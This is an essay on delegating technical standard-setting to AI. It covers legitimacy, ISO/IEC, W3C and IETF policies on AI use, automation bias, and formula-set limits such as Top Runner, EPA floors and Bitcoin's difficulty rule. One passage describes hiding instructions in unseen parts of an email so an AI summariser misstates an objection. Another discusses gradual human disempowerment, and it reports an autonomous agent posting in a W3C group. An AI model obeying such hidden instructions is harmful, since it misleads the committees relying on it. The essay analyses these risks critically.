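Computer systems make it matter more who decides, because they concentrate power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, software that American courts use when deciding whether to detain people before trial. The head of the company that makes it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions at once by telling engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. If one AI system maintained every technical standard, whoever adjusted how it weighed injuries against costs would have similar reach, far more than any committee chair has today.

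Lazar and Danaher differ on who must be able to understand the explanation. Lazar says it is owed to the political community, and that reasonably competent members of that community must be able to judge. Danaher worries that leaving the task to specialists replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts. *Beyond transparency* raises some of the same concern, arguing that two popular remedies, disclosing how a system works and telling people what would have changed its decision, leave people in problematic relationships of dependence. The paper calls instead for explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility. Lazar's requirement suits standards better, since almost no parents will read a burn curve. It is probably enough if ANEC can read the curve, see the reasoning behind the limit and challenge it.

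In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) disputes Danaher's diagnosis. He argues that opacity is wrong only because it leads those who govern to violate the public's rights and their own obligations. Algorithms do not seem to have such obligations in the relevant sense, so opponents of algocracy need another ground for their objection. This gives only limited support to delegation in standard-setting, because the members of ISO or CENELEC would have to put the system in charge. If they owe people reasons for the rules they issue, they still owe those reasons after handing the work to a machine.

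### Where the authority comes from

Lazar's condition of authorisation raises the question of whether people could authorise an AI system. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, argue that good outcomes alone don't make governance legitimate, because procedure also matters. Their earlier commentary, *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (2023), applies this to AI systems that govern and divides public bodies into two kinds. Citizens authorise some directly, as when they elect a parliament, and these authorised bodies decide a society's overall goals. Authorised bodies give limited powers to mandated bodies, such as the agency that handles benefit claims. This chain of authorisation and delegation connects citizens to the official who decides their case.

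On this account an AI system could perhaps be a mandated body, which decides particular matters within a framework people have already set, but not an authorised one. Democracy is partly an ideal of self-determination, and people who let a machine choose their goals would no longer be determining their own affairs, even if it chose better than they would have. To the objection that voters could authorise an AI system just as they authorise members of parliament, Erman and Furendal reply that this assumes an agenda is already set, whereas the people bound by the rules should decide the agenda together. The reply isn't conclusive, since voters also let parliaments set much of the agenda and can vote them out later. Erman and Furendal say only that they find the opposite view "difficult to defend", and they call for more research.

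The distinction applies unevenly to standards bodies. When CENELEC writes a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, its authority can be traced back to EU citizens, though through a rather long chain. ISO's authority can't be traced this way when it starts a project on its own initiative. Erman and Furendal find that Microsoft's internal AI principles lack legitimacy for the same reason, however good the principles may be. An AI system that took over from ISO could not inherit more authority than ISO has.

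The best reply in AI's favor is that most people affected by standards have no say in them now. Critics of the present system agree. Ståhl complains that committees often outvote unions, and Furendal, in *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, finds serious shortcomings in how European bodies write the standards for the AI Act, with company representatives making up over half of the responsible committee. Furendal does not object to delegating to experts as such, and mentions central banks as a precedent.

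The reply weakens the committees' claim to authority but doesn't establish one for the AI system. The committees are also more open to outsiders than the AI system would be. ANEC began proposing changes to appliance standards in 2005, and in 2010 the European bodies adopted six revised standards, the first in their series to cover use by vulnerable people. ANEC called this an enormous success, although it failed to get lower surface temperatures. Level 5 would give such a group no right to an answer or an appeal. A better design could provide both, which would greatly weaken this part of the objection.

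### What agreement produces besides a text

Defenders of consensus also argue that a committee produces more than the text of a standard. Companies that have argued over a limit for three years know what it means, and probably why the alternatives failed. They have also had time to prepare their products and have some reason to accept the result. An AI system that wrote the same text in an afternoon would provide none of this. ANEC points out that even a good standard protects nobody unless people implement it properly.

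CENELEC's Guide 29 shows what can happen when a text lacks this support. The European Commission had asked CENELEC to revise all relevant standards as necessary, and CENELEC's Technical Board approved the guide in April 2007 to help its committees do so. The guide was well founded, and by 2010 the committees had updated a number of standards, but according to the Danish Safety Technology Authority very few of these kept to the guide's limits.

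A supporter of delegation could cite the same episode as evidence that committees with many manufacturers can easily resist a safer limit. If an AI system could have imposed the guide, children would have had cooler ovens years earlier. The point is fair, but it depends on someone being able to enforce the result.

Patent disclosure is a more concrete by-product of participation. A company that owns a patent on part of a standard can charge everyone who implements it, or refuse permission. *Intellectual Property Rights in IETF Technology* (Bradner and Contreras, 2017), also known as RFC 8179, sets out the IETF's policy on this. Anyone who contributes a technology, or joins the discussion of someone else's, must disclose the patents and patent applications covering it that they personally know of and that they or their employer control. People who don't want to disclose must stay out of the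 discussion. Once a patent is disclosed, the working group can choose a different design, and groups generally prefer technology without known patent claims or with a free licence.

An AI system could search published patents far more thoroughly than engineers do, and the IETF does not require its participants to search. But patent offices usually keep new applications confidential for 18 months, so the system could not find those. A participating engineer may know about an application because she helped write it. If an AI system made the decisions, the same duty to disclose could apply to anyone who sends it data or comments. That would recover part of the benefit, although a company with nothing to gain from taking part could stay silent and demand royalties later. It can do that under the present rules too, but only by giving up its influence over the design.

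People may also adopt a good enough standard without having agreed to it. Adobe developed the PDF format on its own and released it in 1993, and people around the world were using it well before ISO made it an international standard in 2008. Europe's market surveillance authorities decided in 2010 to judge the safety of products by the limits in Guide 29, even though committees had resisted it. Agreement probably matters most when many companies have to change their products at the same time and no authority can compel them.

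### When nobody needs the participants

The last argument concerns the longer term. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system rebelling. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought. As AI replaces that work, institutions have less reason to take people's interests into account. Losing influence in one area makes losing it in the next more likely, since those with economic power can use it to influence politics and culture. The loss could eventually become irreversible.

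The argument concerns whole societies, but it can be applied to a standards committee. Companies on a committee listen to one another because each needs the others' expertise and their willingness to adopt the resulting standard. A consumer group has some leverage too, because its sustained opposition can prevent consensus. If an AI system supplied the expertise and nobody's agreement were needed, the group could still submit comments, but it would lose its leverage to make anyone act on them.

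People could also lose the ability to set standards themselves. Danaher describes how Amazon stocked some of its warehouses with an algorithm that put each item wherever there was space, so unrelated products shared a shelf. This saved space and time, but workers could no longer find anything without the algorithm. Similarly, after some years of Level 5's constant adjustments, a committee that wanted to take back control might be unable to work out how the standards fit together. It would also have no members who had learned the subject by writing standards.

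Danaher discusses several ways to keep people involved. He doubts that rejecting algorithms outright would be right, because they bring benefits and may avoid some human biases. Human review would help only if reviewers could understand the system, and it would then give power to the few who can. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain and question the official one, but objects that large organisations would still control the data, that others would have to design the assistants, and that people might just defer to their assistants. His evidence for the last point is that in chess teams pairing a person with a computer, the best human players were not always the best partners, because they overruled the machine too often.

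This last proposal looks more practical now than it did in 2016. A small consumer group can already use an AI system to read a draft and look for weak points, without designing one itself. Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that represent people's interests as a possible remedy, though it is still disputed whether such a system can represent anyone. The worry about deference is as serious as before, and a group that relies on the same company's model as the standards body might get little independent advice from it.

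Public authorities can pay for the representation of people whom a standards committee could safely ignore. Toaster manufacturers never needed small children's cooperation, but the children had an advocate in ANEC, which the EU and the European Free Trade Association fund. That protection lasts only as long as governments want to provide it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to need their citizens less too. Their forecast, based on how institutions have worked so far, is a reason to preserve human expertise and the power to refuse, but it doesn't show that every automated clause brings disempowerment closer.

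### Which objections would survive better AI

Two of these objections rule out some forms of full delegation however well AI performs. More accurate predictions cannot determine whose injuries count or how much a cooler toaster may cost. If Erman and Furendal are right, an AI system also cannot give itself the authority to decide such questions, although Lazar allows that an important enough purpose can sometimes override a lack of authority. That exception might apply in an emergency, but it is unlikely to apply to a toaster standard. Neither objection rules out handing over a clause whose aim people have already settled, provided they had the authority to settle it and can take the clause back.

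Much of the rest of this case depends on how well the systems work and how people set them up. Better explanations would answer part of Danaher's objection, and a disclosure duty for everyone who submits evidence would preserve some of what the IETF gains from its participants. If manufacturers readily adopted standards written by AI, the argument about commitment would weaken.

Gradual disempowerment is different because it gets worse as the system performs better. Frequent mistakes keep human reviewers busy and their skills current, but a standards body has little reason to go on paying them once the system is almost always right.

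## The middle position, in which AI assists and people decide

Members of standards bodies already use AI to research, write and discuss standards. The bodies' advice so far amounts to a middle position in which AI may help with the work but people answer for it and make the decisions. This keeps the existing chain of authority while giving committees access to a reviewer as capable as the one that broke HAWK. Its weakness is that AI's help can shape a decision long before anyone votes.

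### What ISO and the IEC permit

IEC and ISO's *Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, now in version 2.0 (2026), applies to every officer and expert in their technical work. It tells them not to use AI "to substitute for your attendance, participation, or any other decision-making activity".

Beyond that, what people may do depends mainly on who licensed the tool. Individual tools are those that a person obtains alone, whether free, open-source or by subscription. A national member such as DIN can license a tool for its experts, after checking that it handles confidential material securely and that nobody will train AI models on what they enter. ISO and the IEC license the third class themselves, including tools inside their online drafting platform. The guidance lists six uses:

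| Use | Individual tools | Tools licensed by a national member | Tools licensed by ISO or the IEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording, translating and transcribing meetings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Brainstorming and research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting emails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refining, correcting, editing or formatting a draft standard | No | Maybe | Yes |
| Producing or editing charts of research data in a draft | No | Maybe | Yes |
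| Translating a draft to aid understanding | No | Maybe | Yes |

"Maybe" means that the answer can depend on trials and on later decisions by the organisations.

This sorting protects copyright and confidential drafts much better than human judgement. The guidance would forbid a model's edit to a sentence on a personal subscription but allow the same model to make the same edit on an ISO licence.

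The table also leaves out the uses that most affect who decides, such as summarising the comments on a draft, working out which objections the committee has answered, and advising a national body how to vote. IEC and ISO call the list illustrative, so they don't necessarily forbid these uses, and the rule against substitution doesn't define when advice becomes a substitute. A delegate who reads a model's two-paragraph summary of a long draft and then votes yes has, at least formally, attended, participated and decided. Under the guidance, members should verify AI output, and transparency is one of the principles, but an expert doesn't have to tell colleagues that a model wrote a comment.

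### The W3C's advisers

At the W3C, the advice comes from the Advisory Board, which guides the staff on strategy and process. The board has endorsed its *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (24 March 2026), but the W3C and its members have not. It was the board's first public position statement, according to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. Hidde de Vries, a self-described AI sceptic, and the more optimistic Elena Lape wrote the statement.

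The board sees benefits in three kinds of work. People with deep knowledge of a subject can use a model to build quick demonstrations and tests. They can also use it to find gaps in a standard and check its spelling. Models are good at suggesting names for new concepts, too. The risks include copyright claims, leaks of confidential information, harm to the climate, and subtle errors in text or code. Models are also unlikely to help define something that doesn't exist yet, since their training data may lack the latest discussions.

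Two further risks affect who decides. One is what the board calls "second-hand burdening", where automated arguments get longer and less meaningful, and everyone else has to read them. The board also fears that a model taking minutes would attribute views to the wrong people and fill the record with irrelevancies. W3C groups traditionally take minutes by hand, which makes someone stop and interpret how the room understood a discussion, while ISO and the IEC permit AI transcription and notes with any licensed tool. The difference matters because a chair may later rely on the minutes to judge whether an objection still stands.

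The board's guardrails are suggestions. The board lets each person choose whether to use a model and holds them responsible for their output, however they produced it.

That principle assumes there is a person. In April 2026 an autonomous agent called Morrow posted substantive technical replies in a W3C community group on digital credentials, according to Christoph, a participant on its mailing list. In a message quoted by Herman (2026), Daniel Hardman wanted the group to base its decision partly on accountability and saw a problem with one recent agent taking part in its own name. Herman warned that if the W3C restricted AI, people would do the work elsewhere or found their own standards bodies. Both points have some merit. A standards body can hold a member to a promise about patents or remove someone for misconduct, but neither measure has much effect on an agent that its owner can rename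 and restart.

### A flood of plausible text at the IETF

The IETF is the most open of the three bodies and has had the most public argument about AI use. Nick Hilliard raised the problem in February 2026 in a mailing-list thread called *AI slop "contributions" to IETF working groups*. Some participants seemed to be feeding a group's messages to a model and pasting its answers back. A model can produce a reply within seconds, useful or not, but experts have to spend significant time reading it, and Hilliard expected them to burn out. Levine (2026) replied that he didn't think the IETF had any general guidelines on such messages, which he considered basically the same problem as disruptive behaviour, even if their senders meant well.

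The complaint came up in July at the IETF's meeting in Vienna, where Mark Nottingham, a member of the Internet Architecture Board, told a research group on standard-setting that AI-generated drafts were flooding working groups and that some participants appeared to be partly or fully autonomous bots. He added in his slides, *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, that people increasingly learn through a language model what a proposal contains and what a group has agreed. He also listed translation, catching up on missed discussions and testing one's own proposal against others' views as real benefits, and he has built tools for these purposes.

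Nottingham's account is an insider's observation, but Jaime Jiménez of Ericsson has tried to measure how much of the text is AI-written. Jiménez built a scanner that shows an excerpt of each new draft to four language models, at a cost of about $35 per 1,000 drafts. Detection can show at most who wrote the words, not whether the person who submitted them understood them, which was Jiménez's own concern in a panel discussion the previous November. IRTF's *rasprg Meeting Notes* record the advice to delegate tasks, but not understanding, to AI.

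The flood is a particular problem for rough consensus at the IETF, where the number of people on each side isn't supposed to decide the outcome. The hundred recruits in Resnick's example fail because they have nothing new to say. With a language model, each recruit could give a different technical reason that was fluent and more or less plausible, and the chair would have to find out whether any of the hundred was sound.

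Nottingham argues that writing a draft or following a mailing list used to take enough work to show that someone was serious. The need for that work protected experts' attention without any formal barrier to entry, but it has largely disappeared. He concludes that the IETF's openness may have become a vulnerability.

### A reader and a writer who disagree

*Dealing with LLMs in IETF Discussions* (Farrell and Feng, 2026) is the fullest statement of both sides. It grew out of a quarrel that began when Chong Feng used AI to express ideas in English on an IETF list, and Stephen Farrell recognised the style and stopped reading. The two then wrote down their positions together. The paper covers emails, slides and comments but not the text of standards. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and has no standing as IETF policy.

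Farrell lists the usual signs of machine prose, such as excessive praise for the previous message and walls of text, but he is more disturbed by the absence of questions. People who are unsure what a colleague meant normally ask, whereas a model tends to respond as if one possible meaning were settled, so misunderstandings accumulate. Readers can't see which tool the sender used or how carefully the sender checked the result, so they can't be confident that they are discussing anything with the named person. In Farrell's view, the only rational response is to treat such messages like spam, even when the sender is a real and known participant.

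A private reader can do that more easily than a chair can, because the one sound objection that should stop a document may be in a message everyone else has skipped.

Feng, whose first language isn't English, describes using an AI assistant to flag relevant threads and then reading the original messages. Feng forms a position alone, sometimes asking the model for the strongest counter-argument. The model writes an English draft only after that, and Feng revises it until it matches the intended meaning, then sends it personally. The drafts are often too hedged where Feng wants to commit.

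There is a strong case for using AI as a language aid. Some people have precise technical ideas but cannot put them into idiomatic English, and a body that works in English hears less from them. APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, argues that a reader who avoids all AI-assisted text may miss ideas that matter. Farrell accepts that translation could open the IETF to many more capable engineers. Widening access in this way adds to a committee's input legitimacy, provided that the positions expressed are the participants' own.

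Feng proposes that humans originate and AI executes, arguing that AI systems can only recombine what they have learned. That claim about AI is hard to square with the attack on HAWK, but the rule can be defended without it. If a model comes up with a better argument than the participant could, the working group may well want to hear it, but it still won't have heard what the participant thinks.

Farrell and Feng disagree about whether it would be good if readers could no longer recognise AI-assisted messages. Careful users would avoid having their messages instantly dismissed, but readers would lose their main warning that nobody may have thought about a message before sending it.

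### No settled policy

The discussion had not produced an IETF policy by late August 2026. Farrell and Feng tentatively advise people to form a position first, check that the model's text is faithful to it and be open about how they work. They argue more firmly that the IETF should develop guidelines, because confidence in its email discussions may otherwise disappear. Carpenter's *Principles and Guidelines for Assignment of RFC Authorship* (2026) covers the finished documents, known as RFCs. He proposes that human authors remain entirely responsible for AI-generated content and that nobody credit an AI tool as an author. His August version, also an individual proposal, left open whether authors should have to disclose substantial AI text.

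Li (2026) agreed with colleagues in February that the IETF should request disclosure of AI use, and said that reading AI-generated documents nobody had checked felt unprofessional. Another participant in the exchange warned that if the IETF wanted to reject such text, it would need careful definitions and would probably have to handle appeals. Farrell and Feng record the worry that declarations could become as common and as useless as cookie banners. A chair also can't tell from a disclosure whether a participant understands the text, because someone who honestly declares AI help may understand all of it or none.

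Other technical communities have moved faster. Five teams in the Rust programming language project adopted a policy on using language models in contributions to its main code repository (Nelson, 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*). Their reasons closely match the IETF's: polished work is no longer evidence of effort or understanding, reviewers were already short of time, and people were copying messages to and from a model. The policy covers only that repository and takes no official stance on language models in general. This narrow scope may be why the teams could agree on it.

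### How approval becomes a formality

No single permitted use looks like a transfer of power, but several together can leave the voter with little to do. Suppose the toaster committee revises its temperature limit. A model writes the clause, groups several hundred comments and reports that the committee has dealt with all the main objections. One commenter had objected that six-year-olds touch toasters without operating them, but the model filed this under "scope of the standard", next to some complaints about wording. The chair reads the report, and a national body asks its own assistant whether the draft raises any concerns. The assistant relies on the same report and finds none. People approve the limit at every stage without anyone having weighed the objection.

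Flooding makes this more likely. The more machine-written comments a group receives, the more it needs a machine to sort them, and the less its members see of the originals. Christopher Allen, another participant in the W3C community group, reports spending about 80% of his time with these tools on compressing their output to the principles worth keeping (Allen 2026). Committee members with other jobs will be tempted to leave that to a model too. Farrell and Feng also warn that someone could hide instructions in a part of an email that people don't normally see but an AI tool reads. A hostile participant could use this to change how the tool summarises an objection.

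Psychologists call excessive trust in a machine's advice automation bias, and have long studied it among pilots and doctors. People may act on wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. The second is probably the greater danger for a standards committee, because an expert may notice a wrong temperature in a summary, but nothing in the summary would show that an objection had been left out.

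So far, the evidence from standards work is testimony rather than experiment. Farrell and Feng warn that an author can hold a genuine position and still accept a draft that misstates it, and that people who let AI think for them gradually lose the capacity to think for themselves. The W3C Advisory Board also finds language models' subtle errors hard to spot. People can also trust AI too little, as Danaher's chess players did when they overruled the computer. Voters may not all defer to AI, and a voter who distrusts a correct burn calculation isn't exercising good judgement either.

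Shared tools create a problem even if nobody is especially credulous. Suppose that 20 P-members, and no other national bodies, vote on an ISO draft with a hidden flaw, and that each has an even chance of noticing it and voting no. Six negative votes are more than a quarter of the total, enough to block the draft. If the members judge independently, the flaw survives only about 2% of the time. If they all rely on one summary that has an even chance of mentioning the flaw, the flaw survives half the time, just as it would if only one member voted.

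Supporters of the middle position can fairly reply that many delegates already vote on drafts they have barely read. An assistant may help a small national body with one overworked expert understand far more of a draft. AI can also help members monitor the people in charge. Nottingham, for example, suggests asking his tool whether the chairs showed bias at a recent meeting. The same software can therefore make human approval either more genuine or less genuine, depending largely on whether people use it to test a view they have already formed or to get one.

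### What real ratification would need

The time reviewers get should depend on how hard a text is to check, however quickly an AI system wrote it. ISO's 12-week enquiry is long enough for the month of checking that the AES result needed, but not if ten such drafts arrived together. The pressure is mostly to move faster. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026), a notice from the American member of ISO, advertised a conference session on using AI and fast-track pathways to accelerate consensus "without sacrificing rigor". Limiting the drafts that reach reviewers could protect their time. Nottingham asks whether IETF groups should discount drafts until the groups have agreed on what a new protocol is for.

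The people who approve a standard also need expertise that doesn't come from the system they are checking. At least some of them should read the original objections and write down a provisional view before they see any summary, as Feng does with emails. A second model from another company would help somewhat, though it may miss the same problems as the first. Nottingham instructs AI assistants that the human who sends a text must "understand and defend it, not just approve it". A chair can test this by asking a participant to explain an objection aloud. Farrell and Feng record a suggestion that face-to-face meetings and the IETF's slow pace already make dependence on a model easier to notice.

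People must be able to reject a draft in practice as well as on paper. ISO does not count negative votes that lack technical comments, which sensibly discourages groundless obstruction among people who wrote the draft together. When an AI system wrote the draft, the same rule requires anyone who doubts it to justify that doubt in technical terms. An AI assistant could draft the comments, which would make rejection easier but also give people more comments to review.

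A committee that can't write an alternative to the system's draft must also either accept it or go without a new standard. Voters may then approve a limit they doubt because the delay looks worse. Keeping the previous edition in force after a rejection and retaining people who can draft a replacement would help.

A body could check whether its members still exercise this power. A long run without rejections or major changes would be a warning, though good drafts could also explain it. The body could test its members more directly by planting a known error in a trial draft, such as a surface limit calculated for the wrong contact time, and counting how many reviewers find it before the organisers reveal it. Airports test security staff in a similar way with dummy weapons. Standards committees have had less need for such tests because, until now, one of their members had usually written the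 text.

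## Standards whose numbers are already set by formula

People can also decide earlier, by agreeing on a formula and accepting whatever number it produces. This is bounded delegation, because people still set the aim and the procedure. Nobody ratifies each result, so there is no vote that could become a formality.

Governments and engineers were using formulas to set numbers long before AI could draft a clause. Japan does this for the energy efficiency of appliances, the United States for toxic air pollution, and Bitcoin for the pace at which its network runs. The first two are government regulation and the third is part of a piece of software, so none is the work of a consensus body. But each replaces at least some of the argument over a number with a calculation, as a committee would if it let an AI system calculate the surface temperature limit for a toaster.

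### The best product on the market

Japan used to set efficiency targets largely from information that manufacturers supplied, and the savings could disappoint because so much was left to the manufacturers' discretion. A 1998 revision of its energy conservation law introduced the Top Runner programme, which starts from the most efficient product already on sale. The government's handbook, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes how a working group derives a target:

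1. It settles which products the target covers and how to measure them.
2. With the industry's help, it measures every such product on the market.
3. It takes the best result as the base value.
4. It chooses a target year, three to ten years ahead.
5. It adds the improvement that it expects technology to bring by then.

The group then invites public comments, and a government subcommittee approves the result. The process, including legislation, generally takes a year and a half, while an unfinished ISO project lapses after three years. The handbook attributes the process's speed partly to its clear starting point.

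Only the third step is simple arithmetic, and the group must first decide which products count. It leaves out "specialty goods", such as custom-made models and products that rely on a rare technology with an uncertain future, and divides the rest into categories. If all televisions from 15 to 21 inches had to meet the same target for annual electricity use, the best 15-inch set would determine it, and 21-inch sets would probably disappear from shops. The group therefore sets a target that rises with screen size. The fifth step is a forecast. For small room air conditioners, the 2010 target was 3% to 4% above the best products of 2005 because stakeholders judged that improvement feasible, according to the IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC* (2017).

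A manufacturer meets the target on average, weighted by the number of units it ships in each category. Suppose the target is 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A firm that ships 60 units using 90 kilowatt-hours and 40 units using 115 averages exactly 100, so it just passes. The less efficient model can stay on sale as long as the firm sells enough of the better one, which makes a demanding target easier to meet. *Japan's Top Runner Programme* notes that firms that miss the target can face publicity, orders and fines.

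The handbook claims that every product category improved by more than the government had expected, but its own table shows this for only 22 of 26 pairs of figures. One pair matched the expectation and three fell short, the worst with an improvement of 13.1% against an expected 30.3%. The percentages also mix two measures, so a car going from 10 to 15 kilometres per litre counts as a 50% improvement although it burns only a third less fuel. bigEE, an energy-efficiency website, gives a total of 19% by 2009, or 27.1 terawatt-hours, but that estimate assumes products met their targets.

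Efficiency clearly rose in most categories. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the programme, because technology was advancing quickly anyway and beating a target may only show that it was too easy.

### The cleanest 12 percent of plants

The American formula replaced a risk-based approach that had stalled. From 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to list hazardous air pollutants and limit each one by its risk to health, with an "ample margin of safety", but by 1990 it had listed only eight. Congress then wrote a list of 191 substances into the Clean Air Act and told the agency to start from the emission levels the cleanest plants were already achieving. Judge Silberman recounts this history in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008).

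Section 112(d) of the act, in the text published by govinfo, sets the minimum strictness of emission limits for existing plants. In a category with at least 30 plants, the limit must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent of those for which the agency has emissions data. In a smaller category, the average is based on the best-performing five. Lawyers call this minimum the "floor". The agency may set a stricter limit after weighing costs, but it may not consider cost when it calculates the floor.

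If 50 plants emit 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 59 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, the best 12 percent are the six that emit 10 to 15 grams. Their average is 12.5 grams, so the limit can be no higher than that. Forty-seven of the plants emit more than 12.5 grams, including three of the six used to calculate the average.

Even this formula leaves room for judgement. The agency can divide a category by the class, type or size of plant, and this changes which plants are the best six. It ranks plants using data from questionnaires and other sources (EPA, 2015), and the plants supply much of that data. The meaning of "average" has also been disputed. For hazardous waste combustors, the agency once found the median plant among the best 12 percent, identified its equipment, and based the limit on the worst performer with the same equipment, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw. In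 the earlier example, if the worst plant with the median plant's filter emitted 40 grams, the limit would be 40 instead of 12.5. The D.C. Circuit sent those standards back in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001) because they did not reflect what the best performers achieved. Outsiders could spot the problem because they could compare the agency's method with the statute's public wording.

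### If the limit moved every year

Suppose the agency recalculated the limit every year. The 47 plants above 12.5 grams clean up just enough to comply, so the best six now emit 10, 11, 12, 12.5, 12.5 and 12.5 grams. Their average, 11.75, becomes the new limit. If plants keep complying exactly, the next three limits are 11.33, 11.06 and 10.87, and the limit gradually approaches 10 grams, the amount the cleanest plant emitted at the start.

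Real plants would probably stay a little under the limit to be safe, so the limit would never settle. If every plant stays 5% below the limit, then once the limit has dropped below 10, it keeps falling by 5% a year, or about 40% over a decade. Each cut follows from the last, and no one asks whether removing the next gram is worth the cost. Owners of several plants would also have a reason to avoid improving their best one.

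The law instead requires the agency to review its standards at least every eight years and revise them "as necessary", taking account of new practices and technology. Silberman's court held that these words do not oblige the agency to recalculate the limit from scratch, and a later ruling, summarised in Justia's *Assoc. of Battery Recyclers v. EPA, et al* (2013), followed that decision. A brief published by Public Citizen argues that revised standards must satisfy the original formula again, but even then people would start and finish the recalculation as part of a review. Existing plants also get three years to comply with a stricter standard, as the D.C. Circuit (2024) notes, so a yearly formula would issue new limits before they had to meet the first. The statute also excludes from the calculation plants that reached the lowest achievable rate only shortly before the new standard, which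 slightly slows any repeated tightening of the limit.

Congress also postponed the question that had caused the deadlock by telling the agency to examine the remaining health risk after the formula had been applied. In 2006 the agency decided to leave the limits unchanged for 238 facilities that made or used synthetic organic chemicals, because nobody's added lifetime risk of cancer would exceed 100 in a million. Environmental groups wanted one in a million. The court sided with the agency, finding that Congress had deliberately left the matter ambiguous. Ranking plants by cleanliness, as the formula did, could not have settled which level of risk was acceptable.

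A toaster committee could use the same method by requiring every toaster to be as cool as the coolest 12 percent on the market. It would get a number quickly, without first agreeing on which children to protect. But the number would depend on what manufacturers had already built, so it might be stricter than anyone needs or too lax to protect a six-year-old, and someone would still have to review burn injuries afterwards.

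### A difficulty that nobody sets

Bitcoin goes furthest in removing people from the calculation. The digital currency records its transactions in a chain of blocks, and "miners" compete to add the next block by having computers make enormous numbers of guesses. A setting called the difficulty determines how many guesses a block takes on average. More computers would mean faster blocks, so the software adjusts the difficulty to keep the average near one block every ten minutes. Bitcoin Optech's *Difficulty adjustment algorithms* explains that the software does this every 2,016 blocks, using the times that miners write into them.

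Bitcoin's software adjusts the mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which take two weeks at ten minutes each. It multiplies the old difficulty by two weeks and divides by the time the blocks appeared to take. If they took 12 days, the difficulty rises by about 17%. A single adjustment can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. Spark, a company that publishes a guide to the rule, puts the largest fall at about 28%, in July 2021, after China banned mining. No committee approved that change. Every computer that checks the chain did the same calculation and would have rejected a block with a different result.

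Bitcoin's calculation of mining difficulty has been slightly wrong since the system began in 2009. The software measures the time from the first block in a period to the last. There are only 2,015 gaps between 2,016 blocks, yet the software compares the result with the time that 2,016 gaps should take. According to ForkLog, this makes mining about 0.05% too hard, which adds roughly a third of a second to the average time between blocks.

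A third of a second is negligible, but the calculation also never measures the gap between one period's last block and the next period's first block. Miners who control most of the computing power can exploit this by giving nearly all their blocks the earliest times the rules allow and the last block of each period a much later one. The period then looks far longer than it was, so the difficulty falls. The next period can start with an early time again, because the calculation never compares it with the late one. *BIP 54* (Poinsot and Corallo, 2024), a proposal to fix this and three other weaknesses, calculates that such an attack could bring the difficulty down to its minimum within 38 days.

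Correcting the miscount would take a trivial change to the code. *Getting around to fixing the timewarp attack* (Lau, 2018), a message to Bitcoin's developers, names the two blocks the software should compare. But computers running the old software would calculate a different difficulty from those running the new version and reject their blocks, which could split the network. According to Teach Me Bitcoin, every modern node has to reproduce the bug to stay synchronised.

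Poinsot and Corallo therefore leave the miscount in place and restrict the timestamps miners may give blocks. Miners could date the first block of a period at most two hours before the preceding block, and could not date the last block of a period before the first. Old software would accept every block that obeys these rules, so the network could adopt them without everyone upgrading at once. Choosing the two-hour limit also took some judgement. An earlier proposal allowed ten minutes, but experience on a test network suggested that some miners' faulty software might break that rule by accident.

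Even this gentler repair has been slow. According to Bitcoin Optech's *Consensus cleanup soft fork*, developers put off a first draft in 2019 and resumed work in 2023. In July 2026, darosior proposed adding the new rules to Bitcoin's main software for testing only, in *Implement BIP 54 (Consensus Cleanup) without mainnet activation*. darosior (2026) wrote that using them on the real network, "if any, is to be considered separately".

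### What a learned model would lack

These formulas seem to have been tolerable because they are public, aim at a measurable quantity, control very little, and can be changed by someone. This interpretation rests on three cases and has not been tested. Manufacturers may have accepted Top Runner mainly because they could influence the categories. Still, a committee that wanted a learned model (software that derives its own method from data) to set a number would have to find a way to meet all four conditions.

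Publication is the feature of formula-based standards that an AI model would find hardest to match. A plant owner who knows the 12 percent rule can calculate the limit by hand, predict how a new filter would change it, and challenge the meaning of "average" in court. A standards body could publish fixed versions of a model and its data so that anyone could rerun the model and get the same number. This would expose later tampering, but a toaster manufacturer still wouldn't know why the answer was 38 kelvin or which step to dispute. Where a simple formula predicts burns nearly as well as the model, the committee would do better to use the model to find the formula and then adopt the formula.

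Freezing the model also keeps the procedure fixed, as it is in all three cases, where new data change only the number. A model that retrains itself on new data changes its procedure too, so the committee would no longer know what it had agreed to. The committee could treat each retraining as an amendment and vote on it.

People would have to set the aim, as they do for any formula. Block times, emissions, electricity use and burns are all measurable, but for burns someone must first decide how many are acceptable.

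Narrow scope is much easier to provide. Bitcoin's rule can set only the mining difficulty, and a committee could likewise let a model fill in only one value in a clause. The committee could also set bounds in advance. For a toaster's bare metal, it could let the model change the temperature limit by at most two kelvin per revision, keep the limit between 33 and 45 kelvin above room temperature, and require three years' notice to manufacturers. People have already argued for both 33 and 45 kelvin, so even a bad choice by the model would fall within the range that people have defended.

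The outer bounds are needed as well as the cap on each step. Even with Bitcoin's fourfold cap, an attacker can reach the minimum difficulty by repeating the fall in one period after another. The yearly pollution limit would fall by 40% in a decade through steps of only 5%. Each small step looks harmless to reviewers, and a committee that capped only the steps might end up with a limit it would never have agreed to.

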